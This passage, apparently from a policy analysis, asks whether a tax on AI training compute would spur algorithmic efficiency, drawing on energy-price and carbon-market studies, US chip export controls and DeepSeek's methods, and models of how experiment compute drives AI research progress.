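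Energy prices had no detectable effect on the overall pace of improvement. A 10 percent rise in electricity prices did reduce the extra cost of building a more efficient room air conditioner by about a tenth, but gas prices had no such effect for water heaters. Prices most clearly affected which models manufacturers chose to sell.

The table gives their estimates of what raised the average efficiency of the models on sale between 1973 and 1993 (1988 for central air conditioners). The parts don't add up exactly to the total because the effects interact.

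| | Room air conditioners | Central air conditioners | Gas water heaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain in efficiency | 29.7% | 58.9% | 11.2% |
| From energy prices | 8.2% | 16.1% | 5.1% |
| From government efficiency standards | 7.1% | – | 7.6% |
| From neither | 12.7% | 36.8% | −1.1% |

Electricity became 24 percent more expensive relative to the cost of making appliances over the 20 years, so room air conditioners gained about a third of a percent in efficiency for each percent increase in the relative price. The similarity to Popp's elasticity is probably a coincidence, because Popp counted inventions, while much of the gain here seems to have come from models that manufacturers already knew how to make. The estimate is also rough, since the 8.2 percent gain has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Gas prices rose by 69 percent, but water heaters gained only 5 percent in efficiency.

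A training-compute tax could work the same way. A developer that adopts a published method because FLOP have become expensive raises its algorithmic efficiency, A, without inventing anything. Efficiency could therefore rise soon after a tax even if nobody did more research, then stop rising once developers had adopted the methods worth using at the new price.

New inventions seem to matter more over time. Popp (1998), in *The Effect of New Technology on Energy Consumption*, simulated a 10 percent energy tax on 13 energy-intensive industries. At first, most of the savings came from replacing energy with other inputs. In the long run, new technology saved much more, because each year's inventions add to those of earlier years. In later work on the same industries, Popp estimated that induced invention accounts for about a third of the fall in energy use after a price rise.

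### Car engines and the weight of past research

Studies of car makers disagree about what happens to existing technology when fuel becomes expensive. Crabb and Johnson (2007), in *Fueling the Innovative Process*, followed Popp's approach, using monthly data on American patents from 1980 to 1999. They estimated that a $5 rise in the cost of a barrel of domestic oil, about 12 cents a gallon, increased patents for energy-efficient car technology by 9 percent immediately and by many times that over the following two years.

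An effect this fast is hard to interpret. Designing an engine takes longer than a month, so inventors who filed applications that soon after an oil price rise were probably filing for work they had already done. Crabb and Johnson also found no significant effect from changes in the price of gasoline at the pump, which is the price car buyers see. When imported oil became more expensive relative to domestic oil, patenting fell. They suggest that Americans felt relatively well supplied at such times, but this explanation seems fitted to the result.

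In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues studied car-industry patents from individual firms across 80 countries. They separated "clean" patents, for electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars, from "dirty" ones, for internal combustion engines. Firms that faced higher fuel prices, including taxes, produced more clean patents and fewer dirty ones.

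Crabb and Johnson counted every patent in the American class for internal combustion engines as energy-efficient technology. So the same sort of engine patent was part of the increase in their study and part of the decrease in Aghion's. The studies covered different countries and used different prices and methods, so comparing them doesn't settle which is right.

The disagreement matters for AI because a tax could push developers either to refine their current training methods or to look for a replacement. Refinements would probably come sooner, while a replacement might save far more FLOP but take years to work.

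Aghion and colleagues also found that firms' research was path-dependent. Firms with a history of clean patents, or with exposure to other firms' clean research, tended to produce more clean patents, and the same was true of dirty patents. If AI developers behave similarly, a tax would have the most effect on those that already have strong efficiency teams. The effect could also continue after a repeal, since researchers who had spent years on saving compute would be likely to keep doing so.

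### Europe's carbon market

A carbon charge is more like a training-compute tax than an oil crisis is, because a government imposes it deliberately. The European Union's carbon market, which began in 2005, requires more than 12,000 power stations and factories to hold a tradable permit for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit. To limit paperwork, the rules cover only large sites, so a company with one large plant may be covered while a company of similar size with several small plants is not.

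Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change*, used this to match 3,428 regulated firms with unregulated firms that had similar resources and patent histories, then compared how patenting changed in each group after 2005. The regulated firms filed 36.2 percent more low-carbon patents than they would have without the market. Across all roughly 5,500 regulated firms in the data, the increase was 9.1 percent.

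For Europe as a whole, the increase was less than 1 percent, because the regulated firms file only a small part of Europe's low-carbon patents. Low-carbon patenting grew rapidly after 2005, but the carbon market accounts for only about 2 percent of that growth. Calel and Dechezleprêtre also found no convincing effect on the patents of 12,000 companies that were likely to supply technology to the regulated firms or buy it from them.

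The charge was small, with permits averaging about €10 a ton between 2005 and 2009. Calel and Dechezleprêtre calculate that this would raise industrial energy prices by about 5 percent if producers passed on the full cost. Popp's elasticity implies that an increase of this size would lead to less than 2 percent more patents. The regulated firms increased their patenting by more than this, perhaps because they expected permits to become scarcer. Prices for future delivery stayed above the current price, which is consistent with that explanation.

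Most of the early cuts in emissions probably came from burning gas instead of coal, which required no research. Many American power companies had similarly switched to low-sulfur coal under the sulfur permits. A developer paying a tax on every FLOP has no untaxed kind to switch to, so research might make up more of the response than it did in Europe, if moving training abroad is difficult.

### Who does the extra research, and what they stop doing

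A price rise can lead to more inventions only if people are available to make them. Dugoua and Gerarden (2023) followed individual inventors of electricity technology in *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition*. They used differences in natural gas prices between countries, including the fall in North American prices after the shale boom. Expensive gas makes solar, wind and nuclear power more competitive, so it should encourage people to improve them.

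When gas prices rose by 10 percent, inventors who already worked on clean technology produced about 5 percent more clean patents. The number of people entering the field rose by up to 6 percent, depending on their background and the period. Dugoua and Gerarden estimate that a price rise equivalent to a carbon charge of $51 a ton would increase clean patenting by about a quarter in the medium run. Most of the increase would come from inventors already in the field, even though people with no earlier clean patent normally account for about half of clean patents.

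Only 4 percent of clean patents came from inventors who had previously worked on fossil-fuel or related technology but not on clean energy. AI researchers can probably change direction more easily, since someone who designs a model's architecture already has many of the skills needed to reduce its training cost. That would speed up the response to a tax, but more of the extra efficiency research would then replace other AI research.

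The energy studies give mixed evidence on this kind of displacement. Calel and Dechezleprêtre found that regulated firms also filed slightly more patents for other technologies. But Ley and colleagues found that a 10 percent rise in energy prices increased green patents by 3.4 percent and the ratio of green to other patents by 4.8 percent. Taken at face value, these figures imply that other patents fell by about 1.3 percent, though the gap could also be statistical noise. Popp's elasticity doesn't show whether displacement occurred, because energy's share of all patents rises whether inventors add energy research or drop other research.

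New energy research can replace other research, which can remove much of the benefit of induced innovation. In a model of climate policy, Popp assumed that half of new energy research does this, based on American business spending from 1972 to 1998. Under that assumption, allowing for induced innovation made the best climate policy 8.3 percent more valuable. The gain was as much as 43.6 percent when energy research replaced no other research, and as little as 2.1 percent when every dollar of it replaced a dollar of other research.

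For AI, the effect depends largely on which research the developer gives up. Algorithmic efficiency rises if people move from making chatbots friendlier to reducing training costs. It may hardly change if they move from improving training data, because better data would also have given the developer more capability per FLOP.

### How well the comparison with training compute holds

Energy is a small share of most businesses' costs, while compute is among the largest costs of an advanced AI developer, so the same percentage rise in price would give the developer much more to gain from efficiency. The developer also pays for the compute it uses, whereas an appliance maker's customers pay for the electricity, so the maker benefits from efficiency only if customers notice it. Newell and colleagues found that the efficiency of room air conditioners on sale hardly responded to electricity prices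 until the government required energy labels.

But a large share of costs could also reverse the result. Demand for energy usually falls by a smaller percentage than the price rises, so energy bills rise when energy gets more expensive. That corresponds to an ε below 1 in the developer model, where a tax encourages research. The energy studies support the model's prediction for that case but provide very little evidence about an ε above 1. If developers would cut training sharply in response to a tax, even the positive sign of Popp's elasticity might not carry over.

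AI research moves much faster than air conditioner redesign, so the three-year lag for appliances is probably too long for AI. Popp's lag is harder to adjust, because it partly reflects the time inventors took to believe that high prices would last. Developers could read a tax's rate in the statute and respond before the first payment. But they could also do nothing if they expected the next Congress to repeal the tax.

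The speed of AI research also makes the effect of a tax harder to detect. The average room air conditioner in the catalogs became 1.2 percent more efficient each year, so a price effect of a few percent stood out. Algorithmic efficiency in AI has been rising far faster, so detecting a few extra percent would require a very precise estimate of what developers would have achieved without the tax.

Patents would be a poor measure of research into compute-efficient algorithms, since AI developers keep many of their best training methods secret. Secrecy also makes the research more attractive, because a developer keeps more of the benefit when rivals can't copy its method. But those rivals then have to find the method for themselves and can't build on work they haven't seen. The inventors Popp studied could read each other's patents, and Aghion and colleagues found that other firms' research affected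 what a car maker worked on next. It isn't clear whether secrecy would make the overall response to a tax larger or smaller.

The small number of firms is another reason to distrust a precise forecast. Popp's elasticity is an average over thousands of patents, and the European estimate comes from thousands of firms, but only a handful of companies train the largest models. One of them might make a discovery worth more than everything the elasticity predicts, or all of them might find nothing. Researchers would also struggle to repeat Calel and Dechezleprêtre's method, because there would be few similar untaxed developers to compare with the taxed ones.

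The comparison is weakest on the cost of research. An energy tax adds very little to the cost of designing a better heat pump. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, so a tax on training compute would raise the value of their results but also make many of their experiments more expensive. The energy studies measured only the effect of more valuable results. If compute for experiments is a large part of the research budget, an elasticity of about a third is probably too high for AI.

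## Chip export controls as a test of whether scarcity breeds efficiency

American controls on chip sales to China, in place since October 2022, are a closer parallel to a training-compute tax than energy prices are, because they restrict compute itself. Under the controls, Chinese developers have trained models with fewer and slower chips than their American rivals, and one of them, DeepSeek, became famous for training models cheaply. Many people, including Bornstein and Bedi in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, credit the controls for this.

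The controls are a poor experiment, though, because the US government picked the targets, changed the rules almost every year and failed to keep many of the chips out.

### What each round restricted

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls. The table's rows up to August 2025 are based on the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the January 2026 row on the Federal Register (2026) and the law firm Pillsbury, and the last row on CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

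| Date | What the US government did | What it meant for China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licenses for the fastest AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100 | Nvidia sold the A800 and H800 instead, which exchange data with other chips more slowly |
| October 2023 | Set limits on a chip's total processing performance and on its performance density | The A800 and H800 came under the controls, and Nvidia designed the weaker H20 |
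| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory and blacklisted 140 more Chinese entities | Chinese AI chips became harder to make |
| April 2025 | Required a license for the H20 | Nvidia could no longer sell the H20 freely |
| August 2025 | Approved H20 sales in return for 15 percent of the proceeds | H20 sales could resume |
| January 2026 | Began to review sales of H200-class chips case by case, with a 25 percent charge | Approved buyers could get much faster chips |
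| November 2026 | Restricted the use of foreign data centers by companies from embargoed countries, and required licenses for sales to five more countries | Renting chips abroad became harder |

The first round of controls restricted AI training less than it appears to have done. The H800 did the arithmetic of training about as fast as the H100 and was slower mainly at exchanging data with other chips. A year later, the Bureau acknowledged that its original rules had let China buy chips that trained models nearly as well as the best ones, according to *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. DeepSeek used H800s to train V3, the December 2024 model that made the company well known.

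Chinese developers also got access to chips through smuggling and by renting them abroad. CSIS put the number of smuggled chips in China at 40,000 to 50,000 in late 2023. Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could rent time on one in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. Chinese officials also caused some of the scarcity. After Washington approved the H20, they raised security concerns about it and effectively blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had designed for China.

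### How DeepSeek's methods save computation

In a dense language model, every parameter helps process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Training takes roughly six FLOP per token for each parameter used, so training DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta's dense Llama 3.1 uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, so training it on 15 trillion tokens took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or eleven times as much.

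The reported chip hours differ by the same factor. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) gives 2.788 million H800 hours for V3 and 30.84 million H100 hours for Llama, which performed about as well or slightly worse. At DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 an hour, V3's training cost $5.6 million. That figure covers only the final run, not the earlier research and experiments.

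Sanderson and colleagues note that some people have doubted DeepSeek's numbers, but the numbers are at least consistent with each other. Together they imply that each H800 did about 330 trillion operations a second, a third of its rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. The calculated speed for Meta's H100s is almost exactly the same. So DeepSeek seems to have used fewer chip hours entirely because it did fewer operations, not because each chip ran faster.

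This is surprising because DeepSeek also used low-precision training, which should have made its chips faster. Storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 loses some accuracy, but a chip can process the shorter numbers about twice as fast. Presumably the slower links between H800s and the difficulty of spreading experts over many chips cancelled out this speedup.

Low-precision arithmetic doesn't reduce the number of FLOP, so a tax per FLOP would give developers no reason to adopt it. A tax on the price of computation would, because the run finishes sooner and so costs less. A tax office could also count a lower-precision operation as a fraction of a higher-precision one. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek compares its own models this way, counting an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one and a 4-bit operation as a quarter.

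Latent attention mainly saves memory. When generating text, a model stores a set of numbers for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. DeepSeek's design stores a compressed version of these numbers and expands it when needed, which cuts the memory they take up to 5–13 percent of the usual amount. One chip can then serve more users, but training takes about as many FLOP as before.

Sparse attention saves FLOP, mostly on long texts. Standard attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. In the version OpenAI researchers published in 2019, that number grows with the square root of the text's length, so the model compares the last token of a million-token text with about a thousand others. DeepSeek's latest models merge the stored entries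 of neighboring tokens, then select the most relevant merged entries.

### The models of 2026

DeepSeek has kept working on efficiency, but more of that work now concerns running models than training them. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger V4 model, V4-Pro, needs 27 percent as many FLOP per token as its predecessor when processing a million tokens of text. It activates 49 billion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which implies roughly 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. That is three times V3's total, so DeepSeek did not use its better methods to train with less compute.

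V4.1-Flash followed in September. It activates 16 billion parameters when generating text and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, using about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek reports that before fine-tuning, the model matched V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding, so it seems to have reached similar capability with less than half the training compute. DeepSeek attributes part of this improvement to better training data. The FLOP figures are rough because the six-FLOP rule leaves out most of the compute used for attention.

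Most of the V4.1-Flash report is about memory. The model stores 890 bytes per token for the main part of its attention, 437 times less than DeepSeek's first model. A developer short of chips has good reason to work on reducing memory use, because it needs the same chips for training and for serving its customers. A tax that applied only to training wouldn't reward this work.

DeepSeek says V4.1-Flash outscored two Chinese rivals, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM-5.3, on several benchmarks, and beat Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on some (China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026)). It was also extremely cheap. A month earlier, a research firm had found that the smaller V4 model, V4-Flash, was more than 100 times cheaper to run on benchmark tests than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known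 models* (2026)). But running costs are weak evidence of how much compute the training took.

### Did the shortage cause the gains?

In a July 2024 interview, which the newsletter ChinaTalk translated in *Deepseek*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also said that DeepSeek studied new model structures to build stronger models with limited resources.

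Some of DeepSeek's engineering also closely matches the needs created by the shortage. A mixture-of-experts model has to send data between chips for every token, and the H800 does this slowly, so DeepSeek wrote software that lets chips keep computing while the data is on its way. A laboratory with unrestricted chips would have needed this software less. However, the software saves chip time without reducing the FLOP used in training.

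Liang's interview also contains evidence on the other side. Speaking 21 months after the first controls, he estimated that the best Chinese laboratories needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. Model structure and training methods accounted for a factor of two, and data for another factor of two. If he was right, Chinese developers were still well behind in algorithmic efficiency, and some of what they achieved afterward was catching up.

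The research group Epoch AI regards V3 as part of a long worldwide trend in which the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a tenfold saving takes about two years, but V3 came out only five months after Llama 3.1, enough time for a saving of about 1.6-fold.

Much of the remaining gap probably comes from comparing V3 with Llama. Meta had kept to a dense design, and Liang thought Llama's architecture at the time was about two generations behind the best foreign work in training efficiency. The leading American companies don't publish their training compute, so nobody outside them can tell whether V3 was more efficient than their models.

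A more recent comparison has similar problems. According to minutes of a 2026 investor meeting, which DeepSeek has not confirmed, the company was 12 to 18 months behind the American leaders and had about a twentieth of their computing power (Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*). Epoch AI's trend implies that a developer that far behind should need a third to a fifth of the compute the leaders used, which leaves a factor of four to seven unexplained. But the American companies also use their chips to serve far more customers, and a follower can copy published methods instead of discovering them itself.

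Several of the methods are also older than the controls. Sanderson and colleagues trace mixture of experts back to 1991, and before the first round of controls Google researchers had used it to train language models about seven times faster. These older methods look like Hicks's second kind of invention, which is profitable even at the old prices. Latent attention is newer. It began when a young DeepSeek researcher wanted to design an alternative to existing attention mechanisms, and a team then spent months making it work. The idea doesn't seem to have come from the chip shortage, though the shortage may be why DeepSeek assigned a team to it.

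It is also unclear how short of chips DeepSeek was. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, when only four other Chinese companies had as many, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Going by the chips' rated speeds, they could have done V3's final training run in five or six weeks. ChinaTalk cites an analyst's guess that DeepSeek had 50,000 newer chips by late 2024, but the 2026 minutes put its total at the equivalent of about 20,000.

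Other companies under the same controls responded differently. Liang's interviewer said that most Chinese developers had simply copied Llama's architecture. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* (Franzen, 2026) shows that prices still varied widely in 2026. The table lists some of them in dollars per million tokens.

| Model | Developer's country | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark Contributor (Meta) | United States | 0.10 | 0.20 |
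| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, off-peak | China | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | United States | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.AI) | China | 1.40 | 4.40 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | China | 3.00 | 15.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | United States | 4.00 | 20.00 |

These prices are weak evidence about efficiency because they include profits and subsidies, and the models differ in capability. Still, Moonshot charges 20 times as much as DeepSeek for input, and the cheapest model in the table comes from a company that can buy all the chips it can afford. American developers also want to save compute, because they pay for it.

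The controls probably influenced what DeepSeek worked on, especially memory and communication between chips. The case that the controls made Chinese training algorithms improve faster than they otherwise would have is much weaker.

### Research topics before and after the controls

A study of many researchers should be more informative than the story of one company. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted AI papers from 2022 to 2025 on six topics related to saving compute, such as model compression and efficient training. They subtracted the American count from the Chinese count in each quarter and compared the difference with its level in the third quarter of 2022, just before the first controls. The difference grew in several topics, which they interpret as a shift in China's research emphasis.

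The counts can't establish that, because Chinese AI research was growing quickly overall. Suppose China and the United States each publish 1,000 AI papers, 100 of them about efficiency. If China then doubles its output on every topic, it publishes 100 more efficiency papers than the United States, although efficiency still makes up a tenth of its research. Jin and colleagues would need to compare efficiency's share of each country's papers to detect a change in emphasis. They also have data from only three quarters before the controls, too few to tell whether the difference was already growing. Only one of the six topics is training compute, and most of the others concern smaller models or more efficient inference.

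Their other test used GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They counted how often people copied software projects in the five weeks before and after four American policy announcements, three of them export controls, and inferred each developer's country from the time of day. Copying of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 copies per project per week among developers classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those classed as American.

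The baseline for each announcement was the week before it. For the October 2022 controls, that week fell during China's National Day holiday, when many programmers were presumably away, so some increase was likely anyway. Jin and colleagues also used projects unrelated to language models as a comparison, which should remove part of this problem. But even a real increase would show interest in open AI software, which people copy for many reasons besides saving compute.

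Nobody seems to have published the most useful comparison, which is how fast algorithmic efficiency rose in Chinese and American laboratories before and after October 2022. It would be difficult to make because the leading American laboratories keep the necessary figures secret.

### How a limit on chips differs from a tax

A developer that values compute highly enough can pay a tax and keep training, whereas under an export control it can't legally buy the chip at any price. Liang had money and wanted chips, so he would probably have paid a moderate tax.

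The developer model can compare a limit on compute with a tax. Suppose a government halves the number of FLOP that a developer may use. If ε is 0.5, each remaining unit of effective compute becomes four times as valuable, so a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency is worth twice as much as before. If ε is 1.5, each unit becomes only 59 percent more valuable, and the same gain is worth 21 percent less. A limit can therefore discourage efficiency research under the same condition as a tax.

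If algorithms didn't change, halving compute use would take a tax of 300 percent at an ε of 0.5, or 59 percent at 1.5. DeepSeek had a twentieth of its rivals' compute, partly because of the controls and partly because Chinese companies invest less. If the controls were the only reason, they would be equivalent to a 1,900 percent tax at an ε of 1. Even with both reasons at work, the controls were probably a much bigger shock than a 20 or 50 percent tax would be, but their effect on training efficiency is still hard to see.

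Developers would also use efficiency gains differently under a limit than under a tax. A developer at its limit that makes its algorithms 10 percent more efficient still uses all the FLOP it is allowed, and gets 10 percent more effective compute. A taxed developer with an ε of 0.5 would use about 5 percent fewer FLOP and get about 5 percent more effective compute. Chinese developers' habit of turning efficiency into capability is what a binding limit should produce, so it is a poor guide to what taxed developers would do.

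The controls apply only to some companies and chips, so developers have ways around them that a general FLOP tax would close. According to the minutes, DeepSeek has worked closely with Huawei to run its models on Huawei's chips, which takes engineers' time without making the algorithms more efficient. A tax on every FLOP would cover Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's, so developers might put more of their effort into algorithms. But Chinese developers could learn from American research that the controls didn't restrict, whereas a worldwide tax would leave no untaxed laboratories to learn from.

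The controls raised no revenue for their first three years. They became a little more like a tax when the government began taking 15 percent of H20 sales and, later, a 25 percent charge on H200-class chips. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government appears to collect the newer charge as an import tariff when chips made abroad enter the United States for testing on their way to China (Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026)). Even with the charge, the new policy loosened the controls for Chinese developers, who had almost no prospect of buying an H200 legally before January 2026 and may now get one for up to 25 percent more than the normal price.

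## The tax also raises the cost of doing the research

The export controls restricted DeepSeek's experiments as well as its final training runs, and a tax on training compute could likewise apply to both. That would make research more expensive, so developers might do less of it. The developer model did not include this added cost.

### How a laboratory tests an idea

Researchers can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether a change to a language model will improve it, so they train two small models, one with the change and one without it, and compare how many errors they make. If the change helps, they repeat the test with larger models, because an improvement that works at a small scale may not work at a large one. They also run ablations, removing parts of a new method one at a time to see which matter. Before relying on the method in a major training run, they may try it in a run that is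 nearly as large.

The cost of a test rises quickly with its size. By the six-FLOP rule, training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which would cost about $200 at the price DeepSeek assumed for V3. A test with 100 times as many parameters and 100 times as many tokens takes 10,000 times as many FLOP and costs about $2 million. A 50 percent tax would add only $100 to the small test but $1 million to the large one.

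Labs already try to avoid wasting large runs. Anthropic's Science of Scaling team works partly to reduce uncertainty before the company commits the compute, according to *Turning compute into intelligence* from Air Street Press, an investor's publication. A tax on experiments would make this planning more valuable.

### How much compute goes to experiments

Estimates of the share of OpenAI's 2024 research and training compute that went to experiments range from a quarter to nine-tenths. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use the lower figure, based on a report in The Information that OpenAI spent $1 on research compute for every $3 on training. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume the higher figure, citing Epoch AI's analysis *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments*.

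Parker Whitfill is an author of both papers, and the higher figure comes from the later one, so the change may reflect better data. The two figures may also be based on different definitions of training. For example, a company could count every large run as training in its accounts, including runs that fail or never lead to a product.

A tax on final training runs alone would cover three-quarters of this compute in one case and a tenth in the other. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to see how laboratories allocate their compute. A legislature would need the same information to predict how much revenue the tax would raise.

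### What 36 past innovations needed

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) looks at how much compute researchers used to develop 36 innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the FLOP in the original paper's experiments and noted the speed of the hardware. The table gives some examples, with a dash where Barnett gives no figure. For comparison, an H100 chip does about 1,000 trillion operations a second.

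| Innovation | Year | FLOP in experiments | Hardware speed (trillion operations a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens | 2015 | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer, the standard design for language models | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| ZeRO, which spreads a model's training memory over many chips | 2019 | Negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
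| Chinchilla scaling laws, for balancing model size and data | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ | – |
| DeepSeek's latent attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ | – |
| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | – |

Nine of the 36 needed a negligible number of FLOP. Eight of these are ways to do the same arithmetic faster or with less memory, so their inventors could check them without training a model to the end. But they often needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, for example, used the equivalent of 50 H100s.

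Together, the experiments in Barnett's list took only about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half of DeepSeek-V3's final training run. At DeepSeek's price per FLOP, they would cost around $2.5 million, and a 50 percent tax would add $1.3 million.

However, Barnett points out that these figures leave out failed ideas, most of the later work to confirm that a method still helps in larger models, and everything that closed laboratories such as OpenAI don't publish. If OpenAI spends most of its compute on experiments, the compute behind the published successes must be a tiny part of what a leading laboratory uses. But researchers with less compute might have managed with smaller experiments, so the figures aren't a minimum either.

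Barnett then found that researchers could have developed about half of the innovations under a strict compute cap, whether set at the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or at eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The innovations that fit under the cap are mostly older ones and ones that save few FLOP. None of the eight innovations that Barnett dates to 2024 would have fit under the cap of roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, the compute used to train GPT-2. Of the 13 innovations that do the same arithmetic more efficiently, 12 would have fit, compared with only 9 of the other 23. But innovations of this more efficient kind mostly save chip time or memory, so a tax per FLOP would give developers little reason to look for them.

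Excluding innovations that needed almost no FLOP, the compute used in the experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year, while computing speed per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold. Spending on a typical innovation therefore almost doubled each year. Some of this growth may have come from teams using whatever hardware they had, since those with more hardware also used more FLOP. If the trend continues, the median innovation that needs significant compute will take about 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and Barnett thinks compute caps at that level could slow progress.

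Under a tax, a developer could still run any experiment that was worth its price. Suppose each idea takes as much compute to test as latent attention did, which would cost about $265,000, and one idea in 35 works. Finding a method that saves 1 percent of a $1 billion compute bill costs about $9.3 million and is worth $10 million, so the search is slightly profitable. A 50 percent tax on all training, including experiments, raises the cost to $13.9 million. If ε is 0.5, the method's value rises only to $12.2 million, so the developer gives up the search. If the tax exempts experiments, the cost stays at $9.3 million and the search becomes more profitable than it was without the tax.

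### When experiments set the pace

Barnett counts which innovations a limit would rule out. Whitfill and colleagues instead model how quickly research moves when developers have more or less compute for experiments, E. Their equation for algorithmic efficiency is

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

The left side is how fast A rises. λ measures how much extra experiment compute speeds up research, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. Both are positive. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate of A, which is proportional to

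E^λ / A^β.

If E stayed the same, A would keep rising, but by a smaller percentage each year, because A^β would keep growing. For A to grow at a steady percentage rate, E^λ has to grow as fast as A^β. In the long run, therefore,

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E.

If experiment compute grows half as fast, so does algorithmic efficiency. If compute for final training runs also grows half as fast, then effective compute does too.

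Whitfill and colleagues use this to forecast METR's time horizon. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and its time horizon is the length of software task that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes people. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's spending projections implied slower compute growth from about 2028. Under the model, this slowdown would push the arrival of agents that can do a month's work back from 2029 to 2033.

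The forecast depends on the assumption that only compute limits research, which Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge is open to dispute. In their experiment, they compared larger and smaller models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that the time horizon rose fairly steadily with training compute. Since the models in each family used the same algorithms, the comparison can't show what makes algorithms improve, so it doesn't test the assumption.

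A tax at a constant rate makes experiments more expensive once, but experiment compute (E) can still grow at its old rate afterward. Suppose a 50 percent tax leads a developer to cut its experiment compute by a third, and that λ/β is 0.95, an estimate for OpenAI that Whitfill and colleagues quote. Algorithmic efficiency (A) would eventually settle 32 percent below where it would have been. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that A grows about 3.5-fold a year, so the developer would be less than four months behind. A government would have to keep raising the rate to keep slowing progress year after year.

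Whitfill and colleagues also try a version that includes researchers as well as compute, replacing E in the equation with E^(1−α) × L^α, where L is the number of researchers. At OpenAI, α is about 0.67, so researchers have twice the weight of compute. In this version, halving compute growth slows time horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50 percent, a difference they consider small.

The change in a tax's effect on research is larger than that comparison suggests, because most of the 45 percent comes from smaller final training runs. If compute had been growing 4.5-fold a year and staff 1.6-fold, halving the growth of compute would slow the growth of algorithmic efficiency by only about 30 percent. The tax that left A 32 percent lower in the compute-only version would leave it 12 percent lower here, a delay of little more than a month.

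### Whether researchers can replace experiments

A developer facing expensive experiments could hire more people to choose carefully which ones to run. How well this would work depends on the elasticity of substitution between research compute and researchers. Whitfill and Wu estimated this elasticity from 2014–2024 data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and got two very different estimates.

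In their first model, the compute input is the total compute available for research. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and laboratories responded by using much more of it per researcher. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means compute and researchers can replace each other fairly easily.

The second model counts how many experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its best AI model. The best AI models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to researchers' pay, even though each FLOP became cheaper. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers can't substitute for these experiments at all.

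Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and no direct data on research compute, which they assumed was always a third of training compute. That assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so it partly determines the second result. Calculating compute prices differently lowers the elasticity in the first result from 2.58 to 0.89.

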